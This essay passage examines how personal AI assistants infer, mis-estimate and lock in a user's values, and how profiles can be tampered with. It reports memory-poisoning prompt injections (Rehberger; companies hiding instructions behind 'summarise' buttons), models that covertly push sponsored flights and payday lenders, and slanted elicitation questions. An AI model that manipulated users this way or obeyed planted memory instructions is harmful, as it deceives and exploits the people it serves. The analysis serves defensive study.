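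Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the user and the adviser should give each other reasons. The more sudden and important a change of values is, the more explanation the adviser may ask for before it revises its view of the user. This seems reasonable for an adviser that only talks, because the vegetarian can ignore it and eat the dish. It's much less reasonable for an assistant that controls Nadia's accounts. If she says she no longer cares about security and it keeps her money in cash until she gives a good enough argument, it has overruled her. It also risks value lock-in, where a system holds a person to her old values. An assistant that can act on Nadia's behalf can ask whether she is sure, but then it should do as she says.

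### Whether general systems need tighter limits

The distinction between effects on the user and effects on others works fairly well for a feed. When Nadia reorders the posts in her feed, she affects hardly anyone else. But her general assistant writes to her brother, negotiates with her landlord and fills her calendar with other people's appointments. If it could adapt to her only where this affected nobody else, it could personalise little beyond its tone.

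That would be too strict. Refusing the loan affects her brother, but it's her money and she is entitled to refuse. A more workable limit would let the assistant do only what Nadia could rightly do herself or ask a human assistant to do for her. It could then decline the loan in her name, but not forge a message from the bank to make the refusal easier. The same limit would apply to a narrow system, and would rule out a setting on a self-driving car that shifts risk from its owner to pedestrians.

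There is little reason for the moral limits to be tighter for strong personalisation than for weak. More of them are relevant to a general system, because it can do more. For example, the designers of a feed don't have to consider forged messages, since a feed can't write messages.

A stricter standard of evidence for assistants is easier to justify. A feed can act on a rough guess about Nadia's values because she will see the result and can adjust it with a slider. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent with more autonomy does more harm when it pursues the wrong objective, for instance when it is efficient but ignores consent or whether its actions can be undone. In serious matters, an assistant should act on a value only if Nadia has stated or confirmed it. It could still use inferences from her chats to decide what to ask her about.

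A general assistant can also surround a person with one point of view. If Nadia's feed leans too far towards security, her newspaper and her friends may not. But if a single assistant selects her news, summarises her messages and advises her on money, the same lean affects all three, and she has fewer chances to hear other views. This is a reason for the assistant to show her some untailored material and to tell her when its advice depends on her profile.

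In one respect, though, a general assistant can have looser limits than a feed, because it could ask people why they want a narrow range of content. The cap that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest for feeds applies equally to someone who wants only posts about tradition because she is writing a thesis and to someone who is avoiding other perspectives.

The limits should depend on the task, because some narrow systems are more dangerous than some general ones. A general system will therefore need several sets of limits. Nadia's assistant could adapt its tone from the first day without asking. It could apply "family comes before career" to her calendar once she confirms that she means it, but it should ask her each time before it signs a lease.

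## When the inferred values are wrong or out of date

An assistant that stays within every reasonable limit can still serve Nadia badly if it is wrong about what she values. It can be wrong in four ways, and collecting more data doesn't fix all of them.

| Error | Example | Does more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|
| *Mismeasurement*: the assessment produces a wrong score | Nadia fills in the questionnaire in an unusual mood | Usually, because random errors tend to cancel out |
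| *Misreading behaviour*: the system infers the wrong goal from what she does | It takes her Sunday shifts to mean that she prefers work to her father | No, if the data are only more behaviour |
| *Wrong extrapolation*: the system applies a correct value wrongly in a new situation | It knows she values security but misjudges what that means for a lease | Only if the data show why she holds the value |
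| *An outgrown profile*: the values used to be right | She has had a child since the assessment | It can make things worse, if old records outweigh new ones |

### An error of one point

When Nadia asked whether to leave her secure job and start a business, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method multiplied each value's score by its relevance and selected the two values with the highest results: personal security (+1.00) and independence of action (+0.67).

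Suppose she had filled in the questionnaire on a day when she felt unusually confident, and had given each of the three security portraits a 4 instead of a 5. Her average for security would be 4.00 instead of 5.00. Her total across the 57 portraits would be three points lower, so her overall average would fall from 4.00 to 3.95, and every other value's centred score would rise slightly.

| Value | Average | Centred score | Relevance | Product | Product before |
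|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of action | 4.67 | +0.72 | 1 | +0.72 | +0.67 |
| Caring | 4.33 | +0.39 | 0.5 | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| Personal security | 4.00 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| Achievement | 3.33 | −0.61 | 1 | −0.61 | −0.67 |

Security drops from first place to third, so the system selects independence and caring. The prompt wouldn't mention security, because the method lists a relevant value as a lower priority only if its score is negative, and security's score is +0.05. The model would treat Nadia as someone who loves her freedom and has no particular worries about money, so it would be more likely to recommend leaving. She would have no obvious reason to suspect the advice.

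Smaller errors would have had almost no effect. If she had taken one point off one security portrait, security and independence would have tied. With two points off, security would have come second, but the prompt leaves out the scores, so the model would have received much the same instructions. Taking off the third point removes security from the prompt. A designer who tested the method only with small errors could easily conclude that errors have little effect.

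Keeping three values instead of two would have included security here. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose two partly because adding more than two steering vectors weakened each one and risked incoherent replies. They used the same number for prompts to keep the comparison fair. A product that relies only on text doesn't have this constraint, but a cut-off after three values would still exclude whichever value came fourth.

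An error of this size is quite possible, since the typical error for personal security is about 65% of the spread in people's scores. If the spread were 0.9 points, for example, the typical error would be about 0.6 points, and roughly 9% of people would get a score that was wrong by a point or more. Reliability also varies between samples. When Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) gave the PVQ to 703 people in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, personal security was the least reliable of the 19 values, at 0.52. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the least reliable value was humility, at 0.59.

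These figures probably understate Nadia's kind of error. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the ratings of a value's three portraits vary together, whether the value itself or something else causes this. A confident mood that lowers all three ratings makes the score wrong without reducing alpha.

The simplest remedy is to have the person answer the questions again a few weeks later and average the results, which would reduce random errors by about 30%. Averaging would not remove errors the person makes every time, or systematic biases such as the low scores that chat-based assessments give to subjects that haven't come up in conversation.

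### What behaviour can't reveal

Inferring Nadia's values from her behaviour alone is harder, because people often fail to do what they want. She may order all those takeaways because she likes them, or because she wants to cook and keeps failing to. The assistant should leave her alone in the first case and help her plan meals in the second.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

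Suppose a woman can spend each Sunday either working or visiting her father. At least three combinations of what she wants and how she turns her wants into choices would lead her to work every time.

| Planner | How much she wants to work | How much she wants to visit | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | Picks what she wants most | Works |
| Perfectly self-defeating | −1 | 0 | Picks what she wants least | Works |
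| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Works whatever she wants | Works |

Someone who always acts to achieve their goals behaves identically to someone with the opposite goals who always acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer couldn't tell the two apart even by knowing what they would do in every possible situation. This problem is worse than the one Ng and Russell described, which arises even if people always choose well. Watching a person in enough different circumstances can narrow down what they want, but only if the observer knows how well they choose.

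Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the possibility that a person is perfectly self-defeating, however implausible that seems. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A programmer can turn any explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planner, which adds very little to the program. So a sensible account of Nadia and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

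Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does". Her friends would say that she loves her father, worries about the rent and keeps putting off a tiring journey. That explanation takes a much longer program, which would have to specify how strong each tendency is and when it operates. In one experiment the researchers cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would need to include thousands of details like this.

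A program's length depends on the programming language, so the proof applies only to languages that can express operations like the minus sign briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that every sensible explanation is long, but they do not prove it.

**Assumptions about how people reason.** Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. The researchers infer that people share assumptions about human reasoning that they didn't get from observation alone, and that AI systems will need such assumptions too.

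A wrong assumption about how people's choices reflect their values can be worse than no assumption. A common assumption is that people make random mistakes but pick better options more often than worse ones. Suppose a system assumes that if Nadia slightly preferred visiting her father to working, she would visit him on 73% of Sundays. The chance of her working 52 Sundays in a row would then be less than one in a billion billion billion, so after seeing her do this the system would be practically certain that she prefers to work. If she actually prefers to visit but puts off the journey every week, each Sunday makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

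More specific assumptions work better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who built programs that infer a person's preferences along with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Such a program could take into account that Nadia looks up trains every Wednesday and gives up the idea by Saturday. It would still miss any bias its designers hadn't included.

Other information about a person can also help a system interpret their actions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If Ben is already known to hate anchovies, the system can infer that he probably made a mistake. This approach is called *Bayesian theory of mind*, and it uses what is already known about a person's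 beliefs and desires to weigh the possible explanations for an action.

Nadia could tell the assistant that she wants to see her father more often, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people's judgements of their own values and rationality are unstable. Survey answers change with the order of the questions. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. People also tend to miss their own biases. Strictly speaking, an answer is just more behaviour to interpret, and a perfectly self-defeating speaker would say the opposite of what she meant.

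The last point matters little in practice. To learn from Nadia's answer, the assistant has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth and roughly knows what she wants, and everyone who talks to her already assumes this. A stronger objection is that people's answers are unstable, but that is a reason to ask more than once and in neutral words. The result is most damaging for systems that learn from records of behaviour without talking to the person, because another year of records can't correct them.

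### Applying a value to a new situation

The assistant may have correctly learned some of Nadia's values, but she cares about far more than she will ever have occasion to show. It has to predict these other values from the few it has learned. De Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalisation problem*. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

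The problem grows as systems become able to do more. A program that picks the next song only has to predict reactions to songs, and it can draw on the tastes of millions of other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that such statistics would work for choices across a person's whole life, because many depend on highly personal circumstances and some events have never happened to anybody.

He answers that values are connected. People want some things because they expect them to lead to things they want more fundamentally. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because it would threaten his health. A system could similarly infer values from other values, not only from behaviour.

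He also gives a formula in which the value of an outcome is what it is worth for its own sake, plus the difference the person believes it makes to other things they care about. His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and she thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. She expects to lose 8 with the vaccine and 20 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 12 to her. If she dislikes needles enough to subtract 2, it is worth 10. If she believes she is already immune, she thinks the vaccine won't change her risk, so the 12 becomes 0.

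This suggests that Nadia's value profile is missing something important, which is the reason for her +1.00 for personal security. A cheap lease with no right to renew is bad for her security if she dreads having to move again, but good for it if she dreads debt, because the rent is lower. An assistant that knew only her score would have to guess which applies, while one that knew her reason could work it out without having discussed a lease with her.

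Nobody has turned De Font-Reaulx's proposal into a working system, and his examples make building one look easier than it would be. Nearly everybody dislikes scorpions and flu, so predicting these attitudes requires almost no information about the individual, but personalisation matters most where people differ. The formula requires the person's beliefs as well as their values, and it can't be used to work out what the person values for its own sake. Inferring a deeper value from a shallower one is also uncertain, because Miriam might get vaccinated only to satisfy her employer.

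He leaves open what to do when a value depends on a false belief. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they think it is nearly harmless. Smoking comes out as good for them if a system uses their own beliefs in the formula, but bad if it uses the facts. An assistant could tell the smoker the facts and see whether they still want to smoke.

### A test of surface patterns and values

People's choices often have several features in common, and a system may learn the wrong one. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. An assistant that inferred a preference for family doctors, rather than for clear explanations, would recommend even a hurried family doctor over a specialist who explains things well.

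Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned this example into an experiment in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They paired 11 values with 20 surface preferences, such as formal or informal language, which people had rated as fairly shallow and neutral. Five of the values, including security and tradition, came from Schwartz's theory. The other six were moral duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as repairing past wrongs.

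In the first stage, a value and a surface preference always appeared together. In one case, a user choosing between AI tools for analysing legal contracts always preferred the tool that avoided harm and adapted to its users over the one that corrected past errors and worked the same way for everyone. A language model received between 5 and 40 choices like this.

The second stage separated the value from the surface preference. One tool avoided harm but never adapted, while the other adapted but put correcting errors first. The model had to predict which tool the same user would choose. Predicting the first meant it had followed the user's value of avoiding harm rather than their surface preference for adaptable tools.

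Nine models gave 104,725 usable answers and followed the user's value 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, at 23%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest, at 40%. Showing the models 40 examples instead of 5 made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Which value the user held made more difference. When it was tradition, the models followed it 51% of the time.

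In a follow-up experiment, telling the models to generalise from the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

In the first stage, the value and the surface preference explain the user's choices equally well, so neither prediction is strictly a mistake, and the results don't show that these models misunderstand people 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable. They made the two overlap perfectly as a worst case. In real life, Nadia would eventually choose a specialist, or a family doctor who explained nothing. They suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

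The newest of these models date from April 2025, and there appear to be no published scores for the models people use in late 2026. Newer models may well do better, but scores did not improve with model size, which is a reason to test them before assuming so.

In the experiment's checks, people who were told which value a user held predicted the choice that fitted it 91% of the time. Language models also did well when they were told which values the options expressed. Their difficulty seems to be working out the value from a list of choices. A sentence that Nadia has confirmed, such as "I choose doctors who explain things", should therefore be more useful to her assistant than a record of 40 appointments.

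### Values that change

A profile can also be correct when the system makes it and wrong later. Most adults' values change slowly, but young adults' change more. In the Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues, Millennials came to care more about security and independence and less about stimulation between 2008 and 2020. Their benevolence scores in those two years correlated at only 0.25, so the earlier scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in the later ones. The correlation is low partly because of measurement error. One participant's order of values almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of −0.97, though careless answers could produce the same result.

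A single event can change a person's values suddenly. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues, for example, that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they are one, and that becoming a parent may change what they care about most. If Nadia asks her assistant whether to have a child, it can consult only the values she has now. Even a perfectly accurate profile of those values might be a poor guide to how she would feel about her life after having a child.

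Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves together. Suppose that each of Nadia's selves scores the two possible lives out of 10:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a child | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Not having a child | 7 | 6 | 6 |

If the three selves get weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, having a child totals 5.9 and not having one totals 6.1. Swapping the weights of the present and future selves, to 0.4 and 0.5, raises the total for having a child to 6.4 and leaves the other at 6.1. This small change reverses the answer, and a questionnaire about Nadia's values doesn't supply the weights. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from Nadia as a mother means the same as a 9 from Nadia today, and that somebody can predict the mother's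 score, which Paul's argument gives reason to doubt.

An assistant that learns only from the past avoids these difficulties by giving the person's future self no weight. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, make this criticism in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They connect it with value lock-in and present a mathematical model of how lock-in could happen.

The simplest version has three positions in a space of possible values: the user's values, the assistant's estimate of them, and the values that would best suit the user's current circumstances. The best-suited values move steadily. The user adapts to them through experience, while the assistant pulls the user back towards its slightly outdated estimate, which it keeps updating to match the user.

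Four numbers determine the outcome. Circumstances change at speed *v*, and the user adapts at rate *w*. The strength of the assistant's pull is *α*, and the rate at which it updates its estimate is *λ*. Once the system settles down, the distance by which the user lags behind the best-suited values is

(*v* ÷ *w*) × (1 + *α* ÷ *λ*).

Without the assistant, the lag would be *v* ÷ *w*. The assistant multiplies it by one plus the ratio of its pull to its updating rate. The model's simulations use default values of 0.002 for *v* and 0.05 for *w*, which give these results:

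| Pull (*α*) | Updating rate (*λ*) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.080 |

The assistant's estimate lags even further behind than the user does. The paper's measure of total error is the average of the two squared lags, weighted by how likely the user is to leave a task to the assistant. This error always increases as *α* increases (Theorem 4.1), so any fixed amount of pull does some harm, and the error is smallest as the pull approaches zero.

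The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It covers a single user whose circumstances change steadily in one direction, and it assumes that keeping up with those changes is good. The assistant can influence the user's values only by pulling them towards its estimate, so it can't introduce the user to new ideas or help them adapt. Because this influence can only hold the user back, it unsurprisingly does more harm as it gets stronger. The theorem is about how strongly a system influences someone using an outdated estimate of their values. It can sound like an argument against fitting an assistant closely to its user because Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength".

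The model is more useful for showing how the quantities interact. The gap between the user and the assistant's estimate settles at *v* ÷ *λ*, however strong the pull is. Nadia could therefore find that her assistant understands her equally well at every level of *α*, while both fall further behind her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*, because she keeps using the assistant as long as it seems to match her. Sycophancy would make the trap harder to escape by hiding the remaining gap.

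The researchers propose updating the estimate faster. Raising *λ* from 0.1 to 0.5 removes most of the extra lag in the table when the pull is 0.1. In simulations of a sudden change in circumstances, people took longest to recover when the pull was strong and the updating slow. The researchers also suggest weakening the pull when the user is struggling to adapt. But if the assistant does this without updating its estimate, it will pull the user back towards the old values when the pull returns to full strength.

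This second remedy requires the assistant to know how far Nadia is from the values that would suit her best, and the researchers concede that a real system could only approximate this. They also point out that the model can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. If society became more tolerant of cruelty, the values that suit Nadia best in the model would become crueller too, and an assistant that held her to her old values would be helping her.

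### Growth or a passing mood

Faster updating has a drawback even when the change is in Nadia rather than in society. Skimina and colleagues distinguish *value traits* (what matters to someone in general) from *value states* (what matters to them in a particular situation). They asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. A value state depends on the situation as well as the trait. Someone who values caring is more sensitive to situations that call for it, rather than caring all day.

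An assistant that reads Nadia's messages sees mostly value states. Suppose there is a burglary next door, and for a week she writes as though her score for security were +2.00 instead of +1.00. Tomašev and colleagues use an updating rule that blends the old estimate with the latest evidence, where *λ* is the share given to the evidence. If the assistant updates once a day with *λ* at 0.5, its estimate reaches +1.99 by the end of the week, and it might start looking for a flat in a safer area. With *λ* at 0.01, the estimate reaches only +1.07. But if the burglary has changed her for good, the assistant with *λ* at 0.01 needs 69 days to get halfway to her new score.

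No single updating rate handles both cases well, because the evidence may look identical during the first week. A change is more likely to be growth if it outlasts the event that set it off, or if it appears in unrelated parts of her life, such as her savings as well as her locks. Neither sign is conclusive, since grief can affect everything a person does for a year and then ease, while a new parent's priorities may change permanently in a day.

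One solution is to keep two estimates of a person's values, using one that changes slowly for lasting decisions and one that changes quickly for small decisions that are easy to undo. After the burglary, the assistant could put articles about door locks at the top of her news without changing how it invests her savings. If the two estimates still differed after a month, it could ask her whether the burglary had changed what she wanted or was still upsetting her.

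This applies only to values the assistant infers. If Nadia says plainly that security matters more to her now, the assistant should act on that, even if she might change her mind in March.

### Designs that allow for uncertainty

A system that tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of a person's values can ask for more information, leave the decision to the person or keep several possible profiles.

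*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which questions to ask a person and when to stop. It represents the person's values as 32 numbers that it learns from survey answers, and it stores a best estimate of each number and how uncertain that estimate is. To choose a question, it considers many possible sets of values that fit the person's answers so far, then picks the question whose answer should tell it most about how they would answer the other questions that matter. It updates its estimates after each reply and stops when the best remaining question is expected to be much less informative than the first one was.

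On the World Values Survey, the system stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that it got from people's full answers. A standard method of adaptive testing kept at most 42%. This could make a short assessment far more practical, but the improvement from full answers is itself modest. In a separate test on the survey, the part of the system that infers values predicted people's other answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately from their own answers than from another person's. The system can also only choose the most informative questions from a fixed survey, so it can't ask Nadia why she wants a secure home.

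**Deferring.** In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to show why a machine that is uncertain about a person's goals can serve that person better by letting them choose. Suppose the assistant has found a flat and thinks there is a 60% chance that taking it would be worth $500 to Nadia and a 40% chance that it would cost her $400. If it signs the lease for her, she gains $140 on average (60% of $500 minus 40% of $400). If it rejects the flat, she gains nothing. If it asks her, and she takes the flat only when it would benefit her, she gains $300 on average, or slightly less once the interruption is counted.

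The advantage disappears if the assistant is certain, since it would learn nothing from her answer. It also depends on how well she chooses. If she would make the wrong choice 20% of the time, asking would still be worth $208, but at 40% it would be worth only $116, less than signing for her. The assistant would therefore have to know how good she is at getting what she wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed it can't learn from her behaviour alone. A designer shouldn't let it conclude from her takeaways that she can't be trusted with a lease. In any case, it is her home, which is a reason to let her decide even if she might choose badly.

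**Keeping several profiles.** The assistant could store both versions of Nadia's questionnaire result, one with security at 5.00 and one at 4.00, and prepare its advice under each. If she asks how to word an email to a client, the advice will probably be the same, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. If she asks about leaving her job, the assistant would select security and independence under the first profile, and independence and caring under the second. Because the selected values differ, it should ask her about security before it answers.

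Averaging the profiles would leave the assistant with no sign that there was anything to ask about. For example, if it thought the first profile was 80% likely, her average product for security would be 0.81, and security would come first.

The profiles can also contain different explanations of the same calendar. One might describe Nadia as preferring to work on Sundays, and another as wanting to visit her father but putting it off. A well-designed assistant would recognise that observing more Sundays can't show which explanation is right, and would ask her.

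Keeping several profiles of a user's values helps only if one of them is roughly right. Profiles drawn from the same chats may all miss the same things and still agree with each other. When the assistant asks the user to choose between explanations, it should therefore always let her give one that isn't on its list.

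## When someone tampers with the assessment

Someone can also distort a value profile on purpose. If Nadia's score for personal security affects which insurance her assistant recommends, an insurer would gain from a higher score. So would the company that runs the assistant, if the insurer pays it a commission. Nadia herself might like a profile that makes her look kinder than she is.

### Answering as one wants to be seen

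People can easily guess what the portraits in the PVQ measure. *Beyond stone and timber*, a study of how people see historic buildings, used the 21-item version and quotes one portrait as "Looking after the environment is important to them". Anyone who wants to appear to care about the environment can tell how to answer it.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of giving flattering answers. *A mixed methods exploration of self-presentation, authenticity, and role model function*, a study of female influencers in Germany, defines *self-deceptive enhancement* as an unconscious tendency to see oneself too favourably, and *impression management* as deliberately presenting the best possible image to an audience. The study measured each with three questions. Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for impression management but 0.44 for self-deception, so the three questions were a poor measure of self-deception,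 which people can't report themselves.

Centring cancels out flattery that raises all of Nadia's ratings equally, but it doesn't help if she exaggerates a single value. Suppose she rates the three caring portraits 6, 6 and 6 instead of 5, 4 and 4. Changing these three answers out of 57 raises her overall average only from 4.00 to 4.09, but it raises her centred score for caring from +0.33 to +1.91, which makes caring her top value.

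The traditional way to catch someone faking their answers is to add questions about behaviour that is admirable but implausible. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* gives the example "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening". Someone who agrees with many such statements is supposedly faking. However, research has found that these questions often fail to detect faking and partly measure real personality, since some people really are that scrupulous. Schwartz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about values in a 1997 paper subtitled "Much substance, some style". A designer who marked down everyone with a high score on these questions would penalise some honest people.

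Some people will have a practical reason to fake their answers. Suppose an assistant is more willing to hand over personal information to users whose profiles show that they care about others. Nadia's colleague could inflate his caring score and then ask for the home address of the junior who complained about him. The best defence is to make faking pointless. If the assistant would refuse a stranger's request for the address, no value profile should change its answer.

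### The company that runs the assistant

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October the ads were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on the more expensive plans, which include dots.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see anyone's chats or memories, but OpenAI can use both to choose ads. In the original American test, it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier reactions to ads. The settings included a switch for using "past chats and memory". Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reports that under a later policy,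 OpenAI asks users to opt in before it personalises ads.

Advertisers have some influence over who sees an ad. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes buying two ads to find out how the system works. An advertiser can describe the kinds of conversation in which its ad would be relevant, and can upload a list of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match with users. The advertiser can't use a list to single out Nadia, because the list must match at least 25,000 users before it can be used to target an ad.

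Other companies also describe their ads as separate from the answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft places ads below Copilot's reply and selects them using the whole conversation in that session. Google may show ads above, below or, in some countries, inside its AI-written search summaries.

None of these statements describes a company altering a user's profile to suit advertisers. But even without ads, a company has reasons to alter profiles for commercial gain. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that providers know personalisation can lead to longer sessions and more purchases. Nadia would also have trouble checking whether a company kept its promise, because a very small change by the company can alter the advice.

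*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 23 language models, and *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on 12, ten of them open models. In one test, the operator's instructions to the model mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%.

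In another test, the user had already chosen the cheaper airline. The open models still brought up the sponsored flight in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. When the operator told the models to promote payday lenders and the user was in financial distress, the open models mentioned a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 replies. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their replies, but both are old (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o).

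Maier and colleagues also tested a defence in which the user first asks for a neutral comparison table. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the other two. The table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side. The researchers don't expect it to protect people from the payday lenders, since someone in distress may not think to ask for a comparison.

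**Slanted questions.** An operator could also bias the assessment without tampering with the recommendations directly. Jiapeng Li tested this with simulated shoppers in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). In one example, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but pair B is more comfortable and pair A is much better on another quality. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who puts 68% of the weight on the other quality, 22% on comfort and 10% on battery life will honestly answer comfort, and the assistant will recommend B. By the shopper's own weights, A scores 0.760 and B scores 0.525.

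Li compared three ways of instructing the model that wrote the questions, using 40 test cases. With neutral instructions, a separate model recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the question writer that the platform would benefit from one product, while also telling it to stay helpful, changed nothing. An explicit order to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's raised the rate to 70%. This order made 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off.

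The shoppers and their weights were invented, and all the products followed one template, so the 70% isn't an estimate of what real companies do or could achieve. It's also reassuring that the mild instruction had no effect. But the same trick would work in a dialogue about values. An assistant could ask Nadia whether security or tradition matters more to her and never mention independence. She would answer truthfully, and the transcript would support a profile with security at the top.

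**Changes below the profile.** *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes letting advertisers pay to change a model's internal activity. The platform would find the parts of the model that make it more likely to recommend a brand, and advertisers would choose how strongly to boost them. Stronger boosts made the brand more prominent in the replies. The method resembles the activation steering that developers use for personalisation, but it wouldn't change Nadia's profile, so she couldn't detect the tampering by reading it.

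### Statements planted by outsiders

Many assistants keep memories and also read web pages and emails, which gives outsiders a way to write to those memories. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that material from outside a conversation could plant lasting false memories in ChatGPT, which stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat.

Ordinary businesses have since tried something similar. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by companies to promote themselves by influencing assistants' memories. The attempts came from 31 real companies, including a security company, in more than a dozen industries, such as health and finance. The companies hid requests to the assistant behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. A reader who clicked would get the summary, but the assistant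 might also store a note that the company was a trusted source.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many succeeded. It writes that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. The sample came only from email links, so the total number of attempts could be much higher.

The planted notes praised companies and made no claims about users' values. A note about values would be harder to spot. If Nadia found "this insurer is the most trustworthy" in her assistant's memory, she might wonder how it got there. But "she prefers established insurers because security matters to her" would look like something the assistant had worked out itself.

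An outsider who knew what a user had discussed with a chatbot could make a false note about her more convincing. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, found that 17 of 20 popular chatbots shared information with at least one other company, and three passed on readable snippets of the conversation. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that 13 of 25 sent conversation titles to companies that track people online. A title such as "Can I afford to leave my job?" reveals a lot about the user. Both studies measured data leaving the chatbots, and neither reports anyone using it to write false memories.

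### How tampering differs from error

Random errors raise some scores and lower others, but someone who tampers with profiles can shift every user's score in whichever direction is profitable. Suppose an operator adds 0.1 to everyone's score for personal security in order to sell more insurance. Nadia's score could easily be wrong by 0.6 points already, so she couldn't detect the extra 0.1, but across a million users it might sell a lot of policies.

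An auditor could detect the tampering more easily than she could. If the auditor gave 10,000 users the questionnaire independently and compared the results with their stored profiles, the random errors would mostly cancel out. The average difference would be accurate to within about 0.01, so a shift of 0.1 would be obvious.

A lean in one direction wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the assessment, because honest methods can produce one too, as when the model in Yun and colleagues' study rated self-direction too high. The auditor would also need to find out who benefits from the lean and whether it appeared around the time a sponsor started paying.

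Tampering also gives the assistant a plausible excuse for its recommendations. If Nadia asks why it keeps suggesting insurance, it can reply that security is her highest value, and her profile will show the same. She could check a false bank balance against her statement, but she has no such record of how much she cares about security, so she may doubt her own view instead. In Li's experiment, another AI model checked 20 of the recommendations that followed slanted questions and judged all of them consistent with the shopper's answer, although five were clearly poor choices by the shopper's hidden weights.

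### Numbers, sentences and trained weights

The form of a profile affects both who can alter it and how well Nadia can check it.

| Form | Altering it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Number on a visible scale | Takes one edit by anyone with access | She can see it and recalculate it from her answers, but may not notice a small change |
| Written profile | Takes one sentence, which an outsider may be able to plant | She can read it, but may not notice what is missing |
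| Trained weights | Usually requires control of the training or its data | She can't read them and has to test how the model behaves |

If Nadia keeps a copy of her 57 questionnaire answers, she can redo the subtraction that produced her score and catch any edit to it. She has no such check on a score inferred from years of chats, because she would have to rerun the same model on the same messages.

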